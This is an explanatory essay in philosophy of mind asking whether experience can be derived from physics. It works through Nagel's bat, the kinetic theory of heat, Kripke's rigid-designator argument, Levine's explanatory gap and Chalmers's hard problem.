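# Whether consciousness can be derived from fundamental physics, and whether the explanatory gap is worth studying

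## What is meant by experience, by physics and by deriving one from the other

Scientists can explain boiling water and the copying of genes, at least in principle, in terms of particles and the laws they obey. Nobody has explained experience, the felt side of a mental state, in this way, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone could. They also disagree about what the lack of an explanation means. It may mean that experience is something beyond the physical, that people have odd ways of thinking about their own minds, or only that neuroscience is young.

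Chemists have identified about 850 volatile compounds in coffee, of which roughly 40 account for most of the aroma. Furfuryl mercaptan, a sulphur compound with a roasted note, may matter more than any other, according to *High sulfur and nitrogen foods are the main triggers of parosmia*, a study of distorted smell. The molecules drift into the nose and bind to receptors, nerve signals travel to the brain, and the person says "coffee", reaches for the cup or remembers a kitchen. Scientists know how to investigate what the nose and brain do, even where they have not finished. But the coffee also smells a certain way to the person. Someone could trace every molecule and signal and still ask why they come with a smell at all, and why with that smell rather than the smell of burnt rubber.

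Even if English had ten thousand words for smells, we would still not know why certain nerve signals come with a particular smell. The difficulty of describing smells is a separate problem, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Aroma of Coffee* (Mounce, 1989) takes its title from a remark of Ludwig Wittgenstein's: "Describe the aroma of coffee—why can't it be done?" Wittgenstein went on to ask whether anyone had ever felt the lack of such a description, which is a fair point, since people get on well without one.

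### Experience and the bat

"Consciousness" can mean the ability to tell stimuli apart, to report on one's own states or to control one's behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers observes that explaining such abilities looks difficult but not mysterious. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2003), he reserves the name "hard problem" for the question of why any of these abilities comes with experience.

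The usual definition of consciousness in this sense comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), he wrote that a creature is conscious exactly when "there is something that it is like to be that organism". He explains in a footnote that the phrase refers to how things are for the subject, not to what the organism's state resembles. There is presumably something it is like to be a dreaming dog and nothing it is like to be a teaspoon. Philosophers call this kind of consciousness phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience.

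Nagel chose bats because they are mammals, so few people doubt they have experience, and because most of them navigate by sonar, a sense unlike any that humans have. One can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in one's mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day. For Nagel, this shows only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. He wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat, but human imagination can draw only on human experience.

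He also meant the example to make a point about objectivity. Human scientists face no comparable obstacle in learning bat neurophysiology, and a Martian without sight could understand lightning as a physical phenomenon. This is because lightning can be studied from many points of view, and physicists get closer to its real nature by leaving out how it looks to humans. The same approach seems to fail for experience, because leaving out what sonar is like for the bat also leaves out the thing to be explained.

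Nagel warned against concluding from this that physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical, must be false. He thought that nobody yet understands physicalism, much as a Greek philosopher before Socrates could not have understood the claim that matter is energy. Some critics find even this too strong. Daniel Dennett held that outside observation could reach anything interesting or theoretically important about a bat's consciousness, and Kathleen Akins held that many of the open questions depend on details of the bat's brain that neuroscientists have yet to work out. The bat example does make it plausible that a human could know a great deal of physiology without being able to take up the bat's point of view. But the physiology might still settle what the bat experiences, because facts about the experience could follow from facts about the brain even if humans cannot get from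 one to the other by imagination. Asking whether they do requires a stricter notion of "follow".

### Physics, P and Q

Fundamental physics is the theory of the most basic particles, fields and laws. It currently consists mainly of the Standard Model and general relativity. The Standard Model covers the particles of matter (quarks, which make up protons and neutrons, and leptons such as the electron), the particles that carry the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces, and the Higgs boson. General relativity covers gravity. Physicists have not managed to join the two and expect to revise both, so philosophers usually argue about a completed physics. They need only a rough idea of what it will contain. Chalmers describes it as a distribution of particles, fields and waves in space and time, with properties such as mass and charge, and principles by which the arrangement changes.

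Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, turn this into a definition. Let P be the conjunction of all truths about the fundamental entities and properties, in the language of a completed physics, together with the fundamental laws. They stipulate that if anything mental turns out to be fundamental, it does not belong to physics. This stipulation does no harm, though it can seem to prejudge the question. If experience were in the final theory alongside mass and charge, it would be one of the theory's starting assumptions, so nobody would have derived it.

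Let Q be any truth about experience, whether as general as "someone is in pain" or as specific as exactly how coffee smells to one person on one morning. Q is derivable from P, or P implies Q, when it is possible to know by reasoning alone that if P is true, Q is true. Philosophers then call the conditional P → Q *a priori*, meaning that it can be known without evidence from observation. For example, if P implies "someone is in pain", a perfect reasoner with unlimited memory and time, who knows everything in P and grasps the concept of pain, could work out that someone is in pain without observing anything else. If there is even one truth about experience that the reasoner could not work out from P, experience as a whole is not derivable from P.

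Chalmers and Jackson add two clauses to keep the definition from failing for trivial reasons. P describes everything physical but doesn't rule out the existence of angels as well, so the first clause states that the world contains only what P implies. P also doesn't specify where in the world its reader is. If another planet had a liquid that looked just like water but had a different chemical make-up, a reader of P could not tell which of the two planets they were on. The second clause therefore specifies the reader's place in the world. Many philosophers hold that neither clause helps to derive experience. Chalmers argues this for the second clause, on the grounds that someone who knows both P and their own place in the world is no nearer to deducing what red looks like.

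Chalmers and Jackson argue that the absence of the word "pain" from P does not by itself prevent us from deriving facts about pain from it. They illustrate this with a well-known puzzle about knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Readers can see that Smith does not *know* the either-or statement, although the story never mentions knowledge and decades of effort have produced no agreed definition of it. Readers need only a grasp of the concept and enough facts. So if facts about experience cannot be derived from P, the reason is not that P lacks words for experience or that we lack a definition of it.

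### What "cannot be derived" may mean

Given the definitions of P and Q, the sentence "consciousness cannot be derived from physics" has at least three meanings, which people often confuse.

It may mean that nobody has done it yet. This is true, and hardly anyone disputes it, but it is weak evidence about what is possible. Nagel's comparison with matter and energy supports both points, since the Greeks could not have made sense of the idea that matter is energy, but physicists later did.

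It may also mean that the calculation is too large. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that physicists already had the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly gave "equations much too complicated to be soluble" (quoted on a University of Rochester physics page). In *Dancing with Qubits*, Sutor (2019) estimates that it would take about 10⁴⁸ bits to represent exactly the energy configuration of one molecule of the caffeine in the coffee at a single instant. That is between 1 and 10 per cent of the number of atoms in the Earth.

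The numbers grow so fast because an exact calculation starts from every possible way of distributing the electrons over the states open to them. A magnesium atom with 12 electrons and 100 such states has 100!/(12! × 88!), or about 1.05 × 10¹⁵, arrangements. Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*, carried out this calculation, at the time the largest of its kind, in 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer. Even a minimal description of propane, a common fuel gas, gives 1.3 × 10¹² arrangements, but Loos, Damour and colleagues (2024), in *Go Green*, stress that only a tiny fraction of them contribute much to the energy, so a selective method gets very close to the exact answer with far less computation.

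Calculations that once took too much computing can therefore become feasible as methods improve. Nitrogenase, the enzyme with which certain microbes turn nitrogen into ammonia, contains a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms called the FeMo-cofactor. Some researchers had suggested that ordinary computers could not calculate the cluster's electronic structure. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated the lowest energy of a standard simplified model of it, with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole. An earlier attempt had an estimated error of about 63 kilocalories per mole. The improvement came largely from recognising that the task was to rank many competing but fairly simple electron arrangements, 78,750 on a restricted count.

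These difficulties give no reason to doubt that P implies the energy. Chemists know which equation to solve and that the answer would be a number in units of energy. The perfect reasoner, who never runs out of memory, could calculate it. If experience were like caffeine in this respect, the smell of coffee would be derivable in principle from facts about particles, even if no computer could ever carry out the derivation for a brain of some 86 billion nerve cells.

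The disputed claim is the stronger one that even the perfect reasoner could not derive Q from P. If that is right, a reasoner who finished the computation would know where every particle in the coffee drinker's brain goes and every word the drinker says, but could not tell from this whether the drinker smells anything. This claim needs separate arguments, because neither the lack of a derivation so far nor the size of the computation supports it.

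### Derivation and weaker links

We can be confident that experience depends on the brain without deriving one from the other. Enough propofol reliably removes a patient's experience, which returns when the drug wears off. Pharmacologists know a good deal about how this works. Propofol strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that nerve cells use to reduce one another's activity. This is causal dependence as well as correlation, because giving the drug brings about the absence of experience, and anaesthetists can predict the result well enough to plan surgery around it.

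None of this derives Q from P, because the anaesthetist's prediction also relies on a bridging statement, B, such as "people whose brains are in this state feel nothing". Doctors learned B from how patients behaved under the drug and what they could and could not report afterwards, not from the chemistry of propofol. Q is easy to infer from P and B together. The philosophical question is whether the perfect reasoner could have worked out B from P, without asking any patients.

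This is why the two sides do not disagree about anaesthetics. Chalmers, who thinks that Q is not derivable, readily accepts that experience goes closely with processes in the brain, and even that building a brain with the right physical properties inevitably brings the corresponding experience. A person can have excellent evidence of a connection without seeing how it could hold. Nagel describes someone who knows nothing of metamorphosis, locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe, and finds a butterfly there weeks later. If the safe has stayed shut, this person has reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but no idea in what sense that might be so.

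### Two kinds of gap

If P does not imply Q, there is an epistemic gap between physics and experience, a gap in what anyone can know or deduce. The philosopher Joseph Levine's "explanatory gap" is the failure of physical accounts to make intelligible why a state feels as it does, so it is also a gap in understanding. An ontological gap would be a gap between two kinds of thing in the world, experience and everything physical.

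Physicalists deny the ontological gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) gives a standard definition, on which physicalism is true of our world if any possible world that duplicates it physically duplicates it in every respect. The philosopher David Lewis compared this to a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and blanks, and no two pictures can differ in symmetry without differing somewhere in their dots. The definition is probably too weak. A dualist, who takes experience to be distinct from anything physical, could hold that the two are necessarily connected, and that view would meet the definition without being physicalist. But most philosophers agree that physicalists must accept at least this claim about duplicate worlds, and the best-known objections to physicalism are objections to this claim.

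Physicalism requires that P *necessitate* Q, so that P could not possibly hold while Q was false. Derivability requires that reasoning alone lead from P to Q. Many physicalists accept the necessity but deny the derivability. Howell (2015), in *A Priori vs. A Posteriori Physicalism*, finds this "a bit surprising". That is understandable, since if the physical facts guarantee the facts about experience, and presumably explain them too, one would expect a good enough reasoner to be able to derive the facts about experience from the physical facts. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether an epistemic gap is any evidence of an ontological one.

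Chalmers, who is not neutral, sorts the possible answers into types, and four are enough for most purposes. Some philosophers say there is no gap, because an account of everything the brain does, including the drinker's saying "coffee", leaves nothing about experience to derive. Others accept that Q cannot be derived from P but attribute the gap to our concepts, saying that we think about one physical state in two unconnected ways. A third group expects the gap to close when someone finds the missing physical truths or ways of thinking. The rest think the gap is in nature itself, and conclude that experience, or something that gives rise to it, is a basic ingredient of the world.

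## Heat and pain: what a physical explanation achieves and where it seems to stop

Philosophers who say that experience resists physical explanation usually compare it with something physics has explained, most often heat. The kinetic theory of gases is a useful example because it is short enough to go through in full, starting from particles hitting a wall.

### From collisions to temperature

Students meet the derivation in introductory textbooks such as UCF Pressbooks' *Kinetic Theory*. Imagine a box with two opposite walls a distance l apart and N gas molecules inside, each of mass m. Suppose the molecules are tiny compared with the spaces between them, so that we can ignore their effects on one another. One of them heads for the right-hand wall at speed vₓ, where x labels that direction, and bounces back at the same speed. Its momentum, which is mass times velocity, goes from mvₓ one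 way to mvₓ the other way, a change of 2mvₓ. Before it can hit the same wall again it has to cross the box and return, which takes a time of 2l/vₓ. Force is change of momentum per unit of time, so over many bounces the molecule pushes on the wall with an average force of

2mvₓ ÷ (2l/vₓ) = mvₓ²/l

Speed counts twice here, because a fast molecule hits harder and also comes back sooner.

The N molecules together exert a force of Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/l, where the angle brackets mean an average. Since the molecules have no preferred direction, the average squared speed along any one of the three directions of space is a third of the average squared speed overall. Pressure is force divided by area. Dividing by the area of the wall, and writing V for the volume of the box, we get

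PV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩

This result is pure mechanics, and temperature does not appear in it. Experimenters with gauges and thermometers had found separately that pressure times volume rises in proportion to temperature, if one counts temperature from absolute zero. In modern notation their law is PV = NkT, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The two equations have the same left-hand side, so their right-hand sides must be equal. Cancelling N and multiplying by 3/2 gives

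½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT

The left-hand side is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule, the energy it has from moving about. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, it is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules for any gas. A nitrogen molecule has a mass of 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so its typical speed is roughly 520 metres per second, faster than sound. Experimenters have since confirmed the spread of molecular speeds that the theory predicts.

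### Where the bridge comes from

This derivation took the word "temperature" from the gas law, which was itself established with thermometers, so it is fair to ask whether anyone has derived a fact about temperature from facts about molecules. Goshen College's *Kinetic theory of gases* says the gas law follows from the mechanics "if we identify the temperature with the speeds of the particles". Philosophers call such an identification a bridge principle. The anaesthetist's prediction also needed a bridge principle, which doctors learned from their patients. If the link between temperature and molecular motion were also just an observed correlation, physics would explain heat no better than it explains experience.

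The physical explanation of heat is more successful than that of pain because of how we identify temperature. In Einstein Papers' *Kinetic Theory Lecture Notes*, Albert Einstein provisionally defined absolute temperature by the behaviour of an ideal gas and then compared this with the kinetic result. HyperPhysics' *What is Temperature?* defines temperature more generally, by what it does. When blocks of copper, iron and aluminium are in contact and no net energy passes between them, they are at the same temperature, and temperature is the property that indicates whether energy would flow.

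Mean kinetic energy does exactly that. When molecules collide, the more energetic ones on average lose energy to the less energetic ones, and Nave's *Kinetic Temperature* explains that this is how energy passes from a hot region to a cold one. The flow stops when the averages are equal. Li's *Temperature and Distribution* (2025) points out that two different gases in equilibrium have the same mean kinetic energy, so the heavier molecules move more slowly. The perfect reasoner could work all of this out from mechanics. Anyone who also grasps what we mean by temperature can then see, without further observation, that mean kinetic energy fills that role in a gas.

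Joseph Levine describes the general procedure in two stages. According to Levine, in *On Leaving Out What It's Like* (1993), we begin by working out which causal role our concept of a thing describes, largely by reflection, and then scientists discover what fills that role. His example is boiling. A chemist cannot deduce from a theory about molecules that water boils until someone has put "boiling" into the theory's terms. Roughly, a liquid boils when the pressure of its vapour reaches the pressure of the air above, so that large bubbles form and burst at the surface. With that in place, and a full enough account of the forces between H₂O molecules, Levine finds it inconceivable that the stuff should fail to boil at 212°F at sea level. (Philosophers dispute whether everything about water follows from physics in this way.)

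Nothing in (3/2)kT describes how a hot bath feels to the person in it. Scientists left that feeling out on purpose, since it belongs to the bather and not to the water. Nagel's Martian could likewise understand lightning without knowing how it looks to us. Levine accepts this division. In his view, the complaint that molecular motion doesn't explain how heat feels returns to the problem of experience, which the theory of heat was never meant to solve.

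### The same work done on pain

When someone drops a hammer on their toe, they feel a sharp pain almost at once and a dull, burning pain about a second later. Physiologists can explain the delay by the different speeds of two kinds of nerve fibre. Thinly insulated A-delta fibres carry the signal for the sharp pain at roughly 5 to 30 metres per second, while uninsulated C-fibres carry the signal for the dull pain at about 0.5 to 2 metres per second. The toe is roughly a metre from the spinal cord, so a signal takes 0.05 seconds to get there at 20 metres per second and a full second at 1 metre per second. The dull pain should therefore lag by about 0.95 seconds. For an injury only 20 centimetres from the cord, the lag should shrink to about 0.19 seconds, which is hard to notice.

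Meanwhile, the fast signals reach relay cells in the spinal cord, which pull the foot away by exciting the muscles that bend the leg and quietening the ones that straighten it. The other leg stiffens to take the weight. The signals don't have to reach the brain first, so the foot can start moving before the person feels anything. Physiologists can also explain why the toe stays tender. Damaged tissue produces prostaglandins, which make nerve endings easier to set off, and ibuprofen helps by blocking the enzymes that make them.

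All of this explains the causal role of pain, as kinetic theory explains the causal role of heat. Much remains to be found out, but nobody sees a barrier in principle to explaining how the chemistry of the nerve endings leads to limping and swearing. Yet no one can deduce from a conduction speed of one metre per second that the slow signal will produce a burning ache rather than a tickle or the smell of coffee. Scientists could explain heat without explaining how it feels, because they could treat the feeling as an effect of heat on the person. With pain, the feeling is what they are trying to explain, so they can't set it aside in the same way.

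Philosophers usually discuss the matter using the sentence "pain is the firing of C-fibres", which is literally false. Other fibres carry the signals for sharp pain, while C-fibres also carry signals for itch and warmth, and they keep firing when a surgeon cuts into an anaesthetised patient who feels nothing. Saul Kripke, who gave the example much of its fame, admitted that he knew "virtually nothing" about C-fibres. The inaccuracy does no harm as long as "the firing of C-fibres" stands for whatever state of the nervous system turns out to be the best candidate.

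### Kripke's argument

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) compared "pain is the firing of C-fibres" with "heat is the motion of molecules" and argued that the resemblance between them is misleading. His argument uses rigid designators, which are terms that pick out the same thing in every possible situation. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because someone else might have invented them. So "Benjamin Franklin is the inventor of bifocals" is true but might have been false. If two rigid terms pick out the same thing in one possible situation, they do so in all of them, so an identity between them cannot be true in some situations and false in others. Kripke took "heat", "the motion of molecules", "pain" and "the firing of C-fibres" all to be rigid, so each of the two identities is either true in every possible situation or false in every one.

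Both identities nonetheless seem as if they might have been false. We seem able to imagine heat without moving molecules, and pain without C-fibres. Anyone who accepts an identity has to explain this appearance away, which is easy for heat. We are really imagining a world where something other than molecular motion causes the sensation that heat causes in us. Such a world is possible, but that other thing isn't heat, and we only think it is because we confuse heat with its usual effect on people.

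Someone with a rising fever can feel cold in a warm room, but nobody can feel pain without being in pain. Imagining the feeling of pain without C-fibre firing is therefore imagining pain itself without C-fibre firing. We can't dismiss this apparent possibility as a confusion between the sensation and the thing itself, and if it is a real possibility, pain is not identical to C-fibre firing.

Kripke retold the argument as a story about creation. To make heat, God only has to set molecules moving. To make that motion feel warm to someone, He must also make creatures that can sense it. If He makes creatures whose C-fibres fire, it seems that He must still make them feel this "as pain, and not as a tickle, or as warmth, or as nothing". If this extra step is needed, the firing and the pain are two different things.

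Kripke acknowledged that the failure of the usual replies did not prove that no reply was possible, but he suspected that his arguments counted heavily against the usual forms of materialism, an older name for physicalism. The step most open to attack is the inference from what seems possible to what is possible. Arguments from zombies, imagined physical duplicates of us without experience, depend on the same step.

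### From what exists to what is explained

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, tried to accept Kripke's observation without his conclusion. ("Qualia" are the qualities of experiences, such as the ache of pain.) What people can imagine depends on the ideas they have, so pain might be the firing of C-fibres even though we can imagine one without the other. Levine thought a materialist could "just stand pat" and say so, but would still need to explain why the problem arises with pain and not with heat.

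Levine proposed that identifying heat with the motion of molecules explains everything it needs to, but identifying pain with the firing of C-fibres does not. Before anyone knew about molecules, people thought of heat as whatever makes mercury expand, makes some gases rise and so on. That role, he says, "exhausts our notion of it", so once physicists understand how moving molecules play the role, nothing is left to explain. Our notion of pain includes a role too, which is to warn us of damage and make us avoid it, and the firing of C-fibres explains how that role is played. But our notion of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres fits that feeling better than any other. Levine called this missing explanation the explanatory gap.

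The gap also explains Kripke's observation that we can imagine either these firings or that feeling without the other, since nobody can see why they should go together. Levine found this idea in the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who held that the motions of tiny particles produce the sensations they do only because God chose to connect them that way, and that God could have chosen otherwise.

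In his 1993 essay, Levine adds the test that a successful explanation must leave no room for the thing explained to have turned out differently. We can imagine that something other than H₂O filled the lakes and boiled in the kettle, but we cannot imagine H₂O molecules doing everything that chemists describe while the liquid fails to boil. With pain, it seems as easy to imagine the neural firing without the ache as the ache without the firing.

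Levine also made the point with colours. Let R be the full physical story of what happens in someone who sees a ripe McIntosh apple, from the wavelengths of the light to the cells that distinguish them, and let G be the story for a ripe cucumber. R and G explain why people can tell apples from cucumbers, but they don't seem to explain why R goes with the look of red and G with the look of green, since one can apparently imagine them the other way round. Swapping only red and green, though, would disturb the relations of similarity and contrast among colours. Orange looks close to red, for instance, so it would have to move as well. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, Levine later allowed that physical mechanisms can explain much of this structure, but still not why a given place in it should come with redness. It is harder than the example suggests to say whether any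 quality would be left over once every relation had been fixed.

Functionalists instead identify pain with its functional role, so that anything with states playing that role is in pain, whatever it is made of. Levine answers that one can still ask why a state with that role should feel the way pain does. He borrows an example from the American philosopher Ned Block, in which the entire population of China is organised so that, as a whole, it matches the functional description of someone in pain. It seems at least possible that the nation would feel nothing. A functionalist may conclude from this that the physical material matters after all, and return to identifying pain with the firing of C-fibres.

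Farkas, in *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap*, thinks Levine looked in the wrong place for the fit between a feeling and a physical state. An ache fits the role pain plays rather well, even though it doesn't resemble anything about a nerve fibre. Pain is unpleasant, so it makes sense that people avoid what causes it. If injuries felt delightful and people fled from them anyway, we would be baffled. That partly explains why this state comes with this feeling and not a very different one.

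This does narrow the gap for pain, but Farkas explains the role by the feeling, as when we say that a child avoids the stove because burns hurt. Deriving experience from physics would require explaining the feeling by the role. Someone who knew only the role might reasonably conclude that if the state feels like anything, it feels bad, but they would not know whether it feels like anything. Farkas treats this as a further question and concludes that the fit between feeling and role probably does not close the gap completely. It is also harder to see what the look of red has to do with spotting apples. In *Cognitive Phenomenology*, Levine uses "subjectivity" for there being something it is like at all and "phenomenal character" for what it is like in particular. His earlier paper, from 1983, is mostly about phenomenal character.

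### The gravitational constant

Levine himself raised the most awkward objection to his argument. Explanations have to stop somewhere, and perhaps the fact that a certain brain state feels a certain way is one of the places where they stop. The law of gravitation, for example, contains a number, G, which fixes how strongly any two masses attract each other. Physicists measure it at about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, and nobody has derived it from anything deeper. Part of that figure reflects our choice of units, but one can express the strength of gravity between two protons as a pure number, about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, and nobody has derived that either. Yet people do not usually complain that physicists have failed to explain why apples fall.

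He admitted that he couldn't answer this properly, because he had no theory of what makes something intelligible or of when it is unreasonable to go on asking. But he gave a reason for treating the two cases differently. G applies to everything that has mass, down to a single particle. Experience, as far as we know, occurs only in highly organised systems such as brains, and it would be odd for a basic fact of nature to first appear there. He also thought that materialism rules this out. A materialist holds that some physical mechanism makes intelligible whatever falls outside the vocabulary of fundamental physics, so brute facts may occur in physics but not in psychology. The philosopher Terence Horgan made the same demand in 1993, writing that for a physicalist, any "unexplained explainers" must be facts or laws of physics itself (quoted in Symons 2015, *Physicalism, Scientific Respectability,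 and Strongly Emergent Properties*).

This seems right as a reply to materialists. They cannot defend a brute link between brain states and feelings by pointing out that G is brute too, because G belongs to the physics that is supposed to underlie everything else, and the link does not. Anyone who adds the link to the list of basic facts is no longer a materialist. Materialists can avoid this problem by denying that there is any link. If pain is identical to a certain brain state, no law has to connect the two, just as no law connects Mark Twain with Samuel Clemens. But materialists who say this need to explain why this identity looks arbitrary when others do not.

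Levine's answer is much weaker against someone who isn't a materialist. Emergentists believe that complex systems can have basic features that do not follow from the features of their parts, so they accept what Levine finds odd. He has no proof that they are wrong, but the history of science gives him some support. Serious thinkers in the 1920s took chemical bonding to be a basic feature of compounds, and in 1927 physicists began to explain it with quantum mechanics.

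Brute links would also be less economical than G, which is one number in a law that covers all matter. There would have to be links for burning, itching and every shade of red, each relating a feeling to a pattern in an enormous number of cells. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart said in 1959 that he could not believe in ultimate laws of that kind. These considerations make brute facts about complex systems unlikely but do not exclude them. They also have little force against the view that experience, or something like it, is already present in the simplest matter, since the basic facts about it would then be at the same level as G.

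Daniel Kostić argues in *The Explanatory Gap Account and Intelligibility of Explanation* that Levine's account establishes only an epistemic gap. Showing that nobody can intelligibly explain an identity between experience and the brain would, he argues, take a separate argument about where intelligible explanations come from. This criticism is fair, because Levine took his standard from the case of heat, where we start from a role and find what fills it, and he did not show that every satisfying explanation has to work like that. But critics who reject the standard need another kind of explanation that would make the ache less surprising, and that has proved difficult to find.

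### The alien with D-valves

Levine also concluded that if there is an explanatory gap, we could not find out which physical state is identical to pain, even if one is.

Suppose that pain is a physical state, and that humans' C-fibres fire whenever they are in pain. Now suppose there is an alien with a hydraulic nervous system and no C-fibres, an idea Levine took from David Lewis. When something injures the alien, its D-valves open, and it cries out, protects the injured part and later avoids the place where it was hurt. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, in which case the alien doesn't feel what we feel, or it might be the broader state of having either firing C-fibres or open D-valves, in which case it does.

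Evidence from humans cannot decide between the two hypotheses, because both predict that every human in pain has firing C-fibres. The alien will say that it hurts under either hypothesis, because saying so is part of the role that we already know its D-valves play. We could dissect both nervous systems completely and still not know how similar to ours a body must be to share our pain. Functionalists face the same difficulty, because they have to decide how closely an alien's organisation must match ours.

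The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, although it consists of light and contains no molecules. Physicists know it has a temperature because a cold object placed in it absorbs energy until it gives out as much as it takes in, and having the same temperature requires nothing more. The concept of temperature specifies a role, so physicists know which differences matter. Levine argues that if someone could explain how the properties of C-fibres produce the feeling of pain, we would likewise know which of those properties an alien needs to feel pain, but that without such an explanation we have no way to tell.

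The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had proposed settling the case by asking what actually explains the effects of pain in humans. This rule would exclude the broader either-or state, because firing C-fibres explain those effects by themselves. Levine replied that this assumes the point at issue. The rule identifies the state that causes the behaviour, and we can trust it to identify the feeling as well only if the causal role already explains the feeling.

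Levine called the corollary a very undesirable consequence of materialism. It is undesirable, but dualists face it too. If laws of nature link feelings to physical states, we still need to know whether the law for pain applies only to C-fibres or also to D-valves, and the evidence doesn't settle that either. The same question arises for real animals such as octopuses, whose nervous systems became highly complex independently of ours.

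### How Levine's view has changed

In 1983 Levine insisted that his argument did not show that materialism is false. Ten years later he was still defending materialism, mainly because it explains how pain can have physical effects. If pain were not physical, it would be very hard to see how it could make anyone move a foot, or even say that it hurts. By the time of his book *Purple Haze* (2001), according to Closer to Truth, he regarded the situation as an antinomy, a clash between two well-supported conclusions. He saw excellent reasons to think both that experience is physical, since it has physical causes and effects, and that physical terms cannot capture it.

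Chalmers thought this position was unstable. His slides on the book, *Joe Levine's Purple Haze*, trace a change in Levine's view of water. In 1993 Levine held that truths about water follow from the underlying facts by something close to conceptual analysis. In *Purple Haze* he denied this, so neither water nor pain was strictly deducible. Instead, he called the identity of pain with a brain state "gappy", meaning that one can accept it and still sensibly ask for an explanation, and said that the identity of water with H₂O is not. But Levine also granted that, given all the underlying facts, any remaining questions about water are about words, while questions about consciousness are still substantive. Chalmers took this to mean that Levine did regard consciousness as a special case, and argued that he should either explain why a special gap in knowledge is harmless to materialism or accept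 "his glorious destiny as an anti-physicalist".

Levine has moved a good way towards the second option. Reviewing Levine's 2018 collection *Quality and Content* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Frank Jackson picks out several passages that surprised him. In one, Levine writes that he has come to see the gap as "a positive argument for non-materialism about consciousness". He still differs from Chalmers, who takes the argument to be a proof. Levine takes it to be an inference to the best explanation, as when one sees wet streets and concludes that it has rained. In another passage, Levine says that if physical mechanisms cannot explain acquaintance, the direct relation in which people stand to the qualities of their own experiences, then this relation may be brute, and in that case materialism is false.

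Closer to Truth reports that in 2019 Levine said he "strongly incline[s]" towards strong emergentism, the view that experiences arise from physical states according to basic laws of their own. Such laws would be brute facts that first take effect in complex systems, which is what he found odd in 1983. This is consistent with his earlier view, because his complaint then was mainly that a *materialist* cannot accept such facts. But the oddness remains, as does the worry about causation that kept him a materialist for so long. He reports a further difficulty in the abstract of Levine (2019), *On the Meta-Problem*. On the account of acquaintance he favours, it is unclear how our acquaintance with what we experience can supply data for a theory of experience.

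## The hard problem and the argument that physics yields only structure and dynamics

Levine based his argument on pain and C-fibres. A critic could reply that C-fibres were a poor candidate for pain, and that a better theory of the brain would explain what they could not. In 1995 Chalmers argued that no such theory would help, because theories of the brain explain only structure and dynamics, and experience is not just structure and dynamics.

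### Easy problems and the hard problem

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers calls the problems of explaining how people wake up, attend to a noise, act on purpose or say what they are thinking the "easy problems". They are easy only in a relative sense, since he expected the details to take a century or two. But scientists know what a solution would look like, because each problem is about a function, meaning any causal role in producing behaviour. To explain how people report their own mental states, for example, scientists need only find the mechanism that retrieves information about those states and makes it available for speech, and show how it works.

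The hard problem is to explain why any of this activity comes with experience. Chalmers holds that someone could explain all these functions and still sensibly ask why performing them feels like anything.

Someone could agree that neuroscientists have explained how the brain discriminates, combines and reports information, and still ask why the person experiences that information, without seeming to misunderstand any word. By contrast, someone who agrees that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it from parents to children, but complains that nobody has explained why DNA is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene", because being a gene just means doing that job.

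Chalmers thinks doubts about explaining consciousness physically only superficially resemble earlier doubts about life, which biochemists removed. Vitalists, who believed that living things needed a special life force, doubted that chemistry alone could make a body grow, adapt and reproduce. Their doubts were about functions, so they disappeared once scientists showed that molecules could perform those functions. Few vitalists, if any, asked why growth and reproduction come with life.

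The philosopher Paul Churchland suggested a different comparison, with an imaginary nineteenth-century thinker who insists that electromagnetic waves leave out "luminescence". In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, his 1997 reply to critics, Chalmers answers that the wave theory leaves out only what light looks like to someone, which is experience again. These replies weaken the hope that the hard problem will disappear as vitalism did. But they don't show that there is anything beyond functions to explain, which Chalmers takes as his starting point.

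### A worked case: the global workspace

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, one of the best-known theories of consciousness. According to the theory, the mind contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously. They share information by sending it to a central workspace, which Chalmers compares to a communal blackboard that all the processes can read.

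A person reading on a sofa while toast burns in the kitchen can do little with information about the smoke as long as only the processes that deal with smell have it. Once it reaches the workspace, the processes that control speech, movement, planning and memory can use it too. The person says "the toast!", runs to the kitchen and remembers to turn the dial down the next morning. Information about the hum of the fridge may never reach the workspace, in which case the person could not say whether the fridge was running. If Baars is right, he has explained how people can report some information and use it in many ways while other information affects them without their noticing.

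Suppose also that people experience exactly what is in the workspace. This may well be true, and experimenters can test predictions based on it. But the only explanation the theory offers for why the smell of smoke feels like anything is that the information is globally accessible, which leaves open why global accessibility should come with experience. The theorist has assumed that link, much as the anaesthetist relied on a bridging statement about which brains feel nothing.

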